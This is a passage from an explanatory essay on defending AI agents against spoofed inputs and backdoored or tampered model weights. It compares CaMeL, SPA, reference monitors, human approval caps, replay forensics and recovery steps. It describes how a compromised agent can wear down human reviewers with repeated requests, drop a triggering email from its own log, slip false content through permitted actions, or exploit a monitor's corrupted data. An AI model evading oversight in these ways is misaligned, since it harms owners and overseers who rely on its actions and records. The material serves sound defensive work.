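Measured errors are closer to the second case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

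*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasts are about equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

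n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

These were ordinary mistakes, but the Gray Swan competition showed that different models can share weaknesses to attacks too. Poisoned text on the public web could also end up in several companies' training data. Using different models should help most when the attacker has tampered with one company's weights, because that doesn't give the attacker access to any other company's weights.

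An owner who wants protection from both attacks has to use agents that differ in both their sources and their models. For example, one agent could take a supplier's account number from an email, while another, running on a different company's model, takes it from the bank's record of past payments. A simple program outside both agents could then hold the payment if the numbers differ.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

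Another way to protect an agent is to limit what it can do with false information. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a program that carries it out. It never reads emails, web pages or tool results.
2. A "quarantined" model reads that untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. It can't change the program.
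3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Ordinary software checks this record against a policy before each tool call.

If a user asks for an inbox summary, the program contains no payment step, so no email can add one. Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) report in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent solved 84%.

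This protection covers the steps in the program better than the values that pass through them. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the program has to include a payment, and the account number may come from the email. The policy determines whether a false number gets through.

SPA, the design by Girrens and Wang, has a stricter rule. It gives every value a level of trust, and a result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input:

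trust(result) = min(trust of everything it depends on)

Suppose the user's request and the company's records have trust 2, an email has trust 0 and the payment tool requires 2. A payment that uses an account number from the email has trust min(2, 0) = 0, so the software blocks it. But it would also block the payment if only the amount came from the email, which is the case for most honest invoices.

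With the strict rule, SPA completed 29% of the AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 53% without it. The rule lowered the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0% by stopping the four attacks out of 949 that had succeeded without it, all in banking. The fixed plan had already stopped nearly all the other attacks. These results probably understate the rule's benefit, because the benchmark mostly tests planted instructions and the rule is meant to guard against false values. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote the plans, so these completion rates aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's.

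Girrens and Wang suggest setting the required trust separately for each piece of information, or raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. For example, an invoice amount could become trustworthy once it matched a purchase order. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar system, FIDES, and reports "a modest loss in utility".

### What remains if the planning model is altered?

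CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change the plan. But if someone has altered the model that writes the plan, the plan can be wrong before any untrusted text arrives. The rule on trust may not help either, because in SPA, values that the planner writes directly into the program get the same trust as the user's request. The rule would therefore accept a wrong account number from the planner, even though it would block the same number in an email. Girrens and Wang exclude failures of the model itself from what they defend against. *Kairos* (2026), which monitors an agent's effects from outside, also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the model.

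The design still helps in some ways. The planner never reads emails, so a backdoor trigger hidden in one can't reach it, though a trigger in the user's request or a tool's description could. The policy still applies because ordinary software enforces it. If it allows payments only to accounts in the company's records, an altered planner can't pay any other account, though it could still pay the wrong supplier. An attacker who alters the quarantined model instead gains little more than a spoofer would, because the software already treats all of that model's output as untrusted.

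### Limits that don't depend on the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends making no assumptions about the model, so that the case for security holds even if the weights contain a backdoor. A small program called a reference monitor checks every action the agent proposes and blocks those the policy forbids. The monitor blocks a forbidden payment whether the agent proposed it because of a false email or because of altered weights.

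Aljumaily and colleagues tested this with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Their strongest monitor allowed only the tool calls that the current task needed and restricted where confidential data could go. Agents running on two small Qwen models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

The researchers simulated a fully compromised model and tried every attack in their collection. Because the model always obeyed the attacker, defenses that relied on its cooperation failed completely. The monitor stopped every severe action, but something unauthorized still happened in 23% of episodes, which would correspond to three of the 13 tasks. In these cases the agent took a permitted action, such as writing a report, but with false content. The monitor can't fix this by checking the action more carefully, because the action itself is permitted.

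The average harm was only 0.69 out of 10, but the scale rates each tool, not what the agent does with it. Every file the agent writes counts as a 3, whether it contains a typo or a false safety report. An invoice agent is allowed to pay people, so the same gap could be much more costly.

How much a monitor blocks also depends on its rules. Of 33 working variants of the attacks, a simple list of allowed tools would have let through 27, basic checks on the details of each call 18, more careful checks 6, and the strongest monitor 1. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one common network command, which was enough to leak secrets.

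An AI model used as the monitor shares some of the agent's weakness. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that such a monitor is outside the agent but still reads the attacker's text when it judges an action. An attacker can also spoof a monitor that follows fixed rules by corrupting the data those rules refer to. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that correctly follows its rule to use a directory, but the directory is compromised and returns a wrong address.

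### Human approval

A person can catch false content that a rule can't, but an altered agent can keep asking. If a reviewer notices 90% of bad requests and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one of n is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 27% for three requests and 90% for 22. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised agent that faced only human review eventually got a severe action approved in 93% of episodes, even when the reviewer never tired. With tiredness included, it always succeeded. They suggest automatically refusing further requests after a fixed number, which keeps the odds from climbing. Even so, a limit of three in this example would leave a 27% chance.

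Review worked better when a monitor came before it. When the reviewer also had to approve minor actions after the agent had read untrusted text, the share of episodes in which a compromised model did something unauthorized fell from 23% to 9%. This added about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. No people took part, so all these figures depend on assumptions about the human reviewer.

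A reviewer who sees only the false email and the proposed payment may well approve the payment. To protect against spoofing, the reviewer needs other information, such as the supplier's phone number from an old contract.

### Is protection needed at every step?

Raghavan and Schneier, in their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, argue that an agent needs integrity at every step from observation to action, meaning that nobody has corrupted the data, the model's interpretation of it, the decision or the resulting action. A gap at any step can undo the protections at the others. For example, an agent needs both signed emails and attested weights, because either false emails or altered weights can corrupt its actions.

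They also think that integrity can't simply be added to current agents, and that an agent can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs, a smart and secure one is slow, and a fast and secure one must have limited abilities.

Strict rules can make an agent less useful, and how much less seems to depend heavily on how many actions they cover. SPA's strict rule nearly halved the number of tasks the agent could finish, which few companies would accept. CaMeL lowered task completion by only seven percentage points, and the strongest monitor in the simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues still let the agent complete 98% of ordinary tasks. An agent can be allowed to read anything when it only has to write a summary, and be held to strict rules when it makes a payment. If 1% of a company's 10,000 monthly invoices give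 a new account number, and each phone call to check one costs $5 of someone's time, checking those 100 invoices costs $500 a month.

The Byzantine generals result shows how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, provided that enough of the parts are sound and they don't all fail together. Raghavan and Schneier therefore go too far when they write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". With language models, the difficult condition to meet is that the parts don't all fail together.

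### Replaying the inputs

Some attacks will get through, and the owner has to find out which kind occurred. The main method is to replay the agent's recorded inputs through a known-good copy. If the copy also pays the thief, the attack was probably spoofing; otherwise, the agent was probably compromised.

The copy has to receive everything the original did, including its instructions, memory and tool results. *FlashProve-Next* notes that rerunning a model exactly requires the weights, the full context and the seed, the number that determines its random choices. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so it needs the developer's help. A company that runs a quantized model may also struggle to get a good copy. Liu and Tsai found that different compiler settings can produce different files from the same weights, so a mismatch with a rebuilt copy doesn't always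 mean tampering.

Without the seed, the investigator has to compare how often each agent misbehaves. Suppose the suspect agent pays the thief in 9 of 20 runs and the copy does so in 1 of 20. If the two agents were the same, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about once in 240 comparisons. If the counts were 2 in 5 and 1 in 5, the investigator would learn almost nothing.

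Replay also fails if an altered agent has left the triggering email out of its log, so the investigator should use records that the agent couldn't change. Proof of execution could also help. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hardware that signs the model's hash, inputs, instructions and output together, so changing an input later would invalidate the signature. An ordinary signed log from the suspect system is much weaker evidence, because whoever controls the system may also control the key.

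The hardest case is a backdoor in both copies, which can happen if the attacker poisoned the training data. Both agents then pay the thief, which looks like spoofing. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to check whether the inputs were true. If the supplier confirms that every detail in the email was correct and both agents still paid someone else, the agent was already faulty when its developer released it. Replaying the email through another developer's model may give a further clue, though that model could behave differently for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

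### Recovery

After spoofing, the agent's weights and code are intact. The owner has to block the false source, correct any records or memories that came from it, and try to recover the money. If someone misused a signing key, the key's owner has to revoke it, as Nikon did. Reloading the weights doesn't help, because the agent will pay the thief again if the false email is still there.

After a compromise, the owner has to take the agent offline, close the route the attacker used, and restore the weights, code and settings from a verified copy. The owner also has to replace any passwords and keys the agent could use, since the attacker may have copied them. Blocking the sender of a suspicious email is not enough, because the altered agent may respond to a trigger from anyone.

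If the training data was poisoned, the latest official version is not safe to restore. The owner needs a version from before the poisoning, or the developer has to train a new one on clean data. Further training of the existing model is risky because backdoors often survive it. Google (2025) wants to extend signing from models to datasets and tamper-proof records of how developers made each model, and expects this could automate much of the response to a compromise. With such records, an owner could look up which models were trained on a poisoned dataset instead of testing every model.

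### Comparing the protections

Human approval, limits on actions, and replay help most directly with both attacks. The first two can prevent harm, while replay only helps to explain it.

| Protection | What it assumes | Against spoofing | Against compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data | Signers are honest and keep their keys secret | Stops impostors and tampering, but not signed falsehoods | No protection |
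| Signed weights and code | The release was clean, and users run the signed files | No protection | Reveals later changes to the files, but not poisoned training |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker's keys are safe, and nobody has tampered with the machine physically | No protection | Reveals altered software or weights at startup, but not poisoned training |
| Agreement among 3f + 1 computers | At most f are faulty, and the others give matching outputs | Handles a source that gives computers different values, but not one that gives them all the same false value | Works for up to f compromised computers |
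| Independent sources | The attacker controls only a minority of them | Works well | No protection if the agent comparing them is altered |
| Independent models | They don't share a backdoor or a weakness | Little protection if all read the same false page | Works if the attacker has altered only a minority |
| Fixed plan with data-flow rules (CaMeL, SPA) | The planner is intact, and the policy is right | Stops planted instructions, and strict rules also stop untrusted values | Only the policy's limits remain if the planner is altered |
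| Action limits outside the agent | The policy is right, and the attacker can't change the monitor or its data | Stops forbidden actions, but not permitted ones based on false data | Stops forbidden actions, but not misuse of permitted ones |
| Human approval, with a cap on requests | The reviewer has information the attacker doesn't control | Can catch false content | Can catch misuse, but weak without a monitor |
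| Replay through a known-good copy | The log is true, the copy is clean, and there are enough runs | Identifies the cause afterward | Identifies the cause afterward |
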